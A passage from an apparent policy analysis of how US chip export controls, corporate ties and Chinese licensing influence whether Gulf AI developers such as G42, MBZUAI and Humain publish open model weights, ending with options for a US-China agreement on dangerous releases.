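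BIS does threaten to restrict future shipments. Its November 2026 rule gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The threat concerns a data centre's customers, not the models a company uses.

G42's break with Huawei is good evidence that fear of losing US chips leads companies to comply when Washington makes a clear demand. No comparable demand about base models is known. MBZUAI might have guessed that one was coming, but Humain, which had more at stake in its next licence, still hired MiniMax.

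Gulf governments also had reason to think Washington was relaxing its stance on China. In August 2025 President Trump loosened restrictions on selling some less advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington research organisation, observed that people in the Gulf took this as a sign of a more accommodating and transactional policy (AGSI).

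Five months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. MBZUAI used the same chip to train K2 Horizon. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that American customers have enough supply and that shipments of a chip to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

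BIS's summary of these conditions includes nothing about publishing models. Washington was therefore willing to consider selling chips to the Chinese companies whose models Gulf developers download, without asking those companies to keep their weights private. Humain could reasonably doubt that it would lose its own chips for using one of their models.

### American owners and directors

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has sat on G42's board since 2024, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, is a trustee of MBZUAI. Either could object to a release in private. The choice of base models fits this explanation quite well. G42 and MBZUAI, which have American directors or trustees, now train their own models, while Humain, owned by the Saudi wealth fund and the state oil company, commissioned one from a developer in Shanghai.

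But the same pattern would appear even without pressure from directors. BIS had threatened G42 before Microsoft invested, so the company already had reason to be careful about China. The Emirati developers also had more experience training large models and less need for a foreign base model.

The directors' commercial interests don't clearly favour secrecy either. AMD can sell more chips when more organisations run open models on their own machines, whoever made the models. Microsoft would suffer if G42 embarrassed it in Washington, but Inception and its partners published 20 Jais models four months after Microsoft's investment. Selling most of G42 to American investors would test this channel better, because a majority owner can stop a release, which a single director usually can't do.

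### Contracts with cloud and chip companies

Cloud providers could refuse to serve a developer whose releases they disliked. TII trained Falcon models on Amazon's cloud and SDAIA trained ALLaM on Microsoft's, but neither provider is known to have restricted what its customer could publish. Microsoft's known terms with G42 restrict Chinese customers but do not restrict Chinese models.

Chip companies have even less reason to interfere. On 31 August 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported that AMD, Cisco and Humain had started operating their joint AI infrastructure. Humain announced its MiniMax model three days later, and in October it expanded its deal with Nvidia. Nvidia offers MiniMax-M3 for trial use, so it would have little basis for objecting to a customer's choice of the same model.

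Meta, Alibaba and MiniMax have had more documented influence over Gulf releases than any American chip supplier, because the contracts that have visibly affected those releases are the licences for these companies' models. Meta's terms carried over to the first ALLaM model. The K2 team deleted some training text because of the terms of Meta's Llama and one version of Alibaba's Qwen. MiniMax's terms are due to cover humain-m3.

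### Security rules

G42 screens staff, logs activity and controls access wherever it keeps licensed American chips. These measures help protect closed models, such as OpenAI's, but they could hinder an open release. To release a model trained there, a developer would have to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of the building, which a monitoring system might wrongly flag as theft. The operator would probably have to approve the transfer. Staff screening could also keep out engineers from a Chinese partner such as MiniMax.

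No Gulf developer is known to have delayed a release for this reason. MBZUAI published hundreds of intermediate versions of its K2 Horizon models, but they may never have been in a building with these controls. By contrast, Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule left the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make closed weights harder to protect from theft.

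### Why the developers chose differently

The type of institution explains much of the difference in openness. A university gains reputation when other researchers can check and reuse its work, so MBZUAI benefits from publishing data and logs that a company would keep private. TII, a state research institute, mainly wants recognition and users, and has less need to earn money from its models.

G42 makes its money mainly from data centres, cloud services and applications, so it can give Jais away at little cost. Humain sells access to models, so it has more to lose from free copies.

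The two countries also started from different technical positions. By the end of 2023, teams in the UAE had trained Falcon 180B and a 30-billion-parameter Jais from scratch. The largest model Saudi Arabia is known to have trained from scratch is the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM. Humain therefore had more to gain from starting with somebody else's model.

CNAS describes choosing a starting point as a trade-off between performance and control. All the government-backed models in its index that were trained from scratch were far behind the best models, and about two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, which it did better than one of Meta's Llama models. MBZUAI accepted lower scores at some model sizes to control the whole training process, while Humain gave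 up some control to get a strong Arabic model within three months.

BIS made G42 choose between American and Chinese suppliers, whereas Humain got its chips without Saudi Arabia giving up its Chinese partnerships.

### Do analysts think the Gulf is bound or hedging?

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that the approvals keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as its data centres grow. He sees them as a template for East Africa and South Asia, where clear rules could persuade governments to choose American technology over Chinese. His argument describes the Gulf's chips well but is weaker for AI models, because Humain put a Chinese one on the market ten months after the approval he discusses.

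Other writers had expected something similar. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), published three months before humain-m3, called the region's shift towards American partners fragile. It noted that Chinese networks and data centres were still operating there, and that a US strategy centred on chips might struggle to counter cheap, capable Chinese open models. CSET warned that without good governance and lasting American leverage, the partnerships could become American-led "in name only".

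*Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts some of the blame on Washington, saying that the 2023 chip restrictions delayed important Gulf projects and that Chinese companies then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. This may well explain some earlier deals, but not humain-m3, because Humain commissioned a Chinese model when American chips were becoming easier to get.

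Hedging can also mean working with European companies rather than Chinese ones. Just Security notes that the Emirati fund MGX has increased its commitment to a Paris data centre whose main tenant is Mistral, and that Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. It interprets both as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. Humain's agreement with Mistral fits this interpretation.

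Some explanations have little to do with diplomacy. Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that mistrust of American data rules is pushing middle powers towards open-source models and domestic computing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes a supply problem. Meta's AI chief said its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after the model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards were applied. If Meta keeps its best models closed, the many national projects built on Llama will need a new base.

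Congress's advisory commission on economic and security relations with China (USCC) is concerned about standards. Its *Two Loops* (2026) argues that American models keep a narrow lead in capability, but that cheap, open Chinese models could win most of the world's users and shape technical norms. CNAS's figures suggest that in mid-2026 American models were still well ahead of Chinese ones as the base for government projects.

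CNAS nonetheless advises Washington to stop aiming for full adoption of American technology, because not even close allies will accept that much dependence. It also wants access to that technology to be more predictable. 华尔街见闻, writing from a Chinese point of view, similarly argues that the harder the United States pushes its complete package, the more reason other countries have to look for a second supplier. Both arguments count against a condition on base models, because it would make American chips less attractive and confirm the fear of dependence that leads governments to seek alternatives.

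### What a US–China agreement could require

If the two governments agreed that nobody should publish the weights of models above some level of danger, such as one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the agreement would have to cover developers in other countries. Each government has a different way of influencing those in the Gulf.

| Measure | Gulf developers affected | How a developer could avoid it |
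|---|---|---|
| Publication condition in a US chip licence | Humain | Train on rented machines, or have a partner do the training |
| Publication condition for approved recipients in the UAE | G42 | Rely on chips already delivered |
| Conditions that US cloud companies pass on to customers | TII and MBZUAI, if they rent from these companies | Use another provider |
| Chinese licence for new open releases | Anyone who wants the newest Chinese base | Use an older base or one from another country |
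| Chinese licence for models made to order | Humain | Download a published model and train it at home |

Washington could act quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its November rule into force the day it was published and left public comments until afterwards. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the White House can evidently use chip controls for its own priorities. But the administration has already given up some of its bargaining power in the UAE. Just Security calls control over computing power potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and criticises the administration for asking so little in return.

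Congressman John Moolenaar's 2025 proposal to keep the weights of frontier models under American control goes much further, since it would rule out even safe open models. Nvidia's objection that blanket restrictions would weaken cyber defence also applies to it. A narrower condition, requiring developers to test for specific dangers before publication, would answer part of that objection. The published safety tests for K2 Horizon did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so even this condition would have meant extra work for MBZUAI.

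Beijing could act earlier in the process, because it has authority over the companies that make the base models. Its October 2026 draft would require a simplified licence before a developer openly released restricted technology, and officials could make that licence depend on safety tests. They could also tell MiniMax to put conditions on derivatives in its contracts with foreign customers. The draft has not stopped ordinary releases so far. A week after Beijing published it, MiniMax released the weights of another 428-billion-parameter model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). If the USCC is right about how China benefits from open models, restricting them would also hurt China commercially.

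These powers overlap most at Humain, which needs licensed American chips and currently relies on a Chinese base model. They are weakest at MBZUAI, which trains its own base models and publishes the most. MBZUAI uses text generated by Chinese models, but it could keep using the models it already has. An agreement that worked only through chips and base models would therefore restrict Humain more than MBZUAI, the developer most likely to publish a very strong model. To close that gap, Washington and Beijing would need the Emirati and Saudi governments to take part.

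A violation would be easy to detect because the released model would be public. The US could then stop the next chip shipment and China could withhold the next base model, but neither penalty would retrieve the released weights.

The models that are already public would also remain available for further training, which needs few chips. The training that turned MiniMax-M3 into humain-m3 took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. On 128 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, it would take

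1.4 × 10²³ / (128 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 32 days. That is a sixth of the computing power at which BIS's November rule starts to restrict data centres that serve Chinese companies. A group that wanted to train M3 for a harmful purpose could do so with a similar cluster, and it would need neither a new Chinese model nor a large shipment of American chips.
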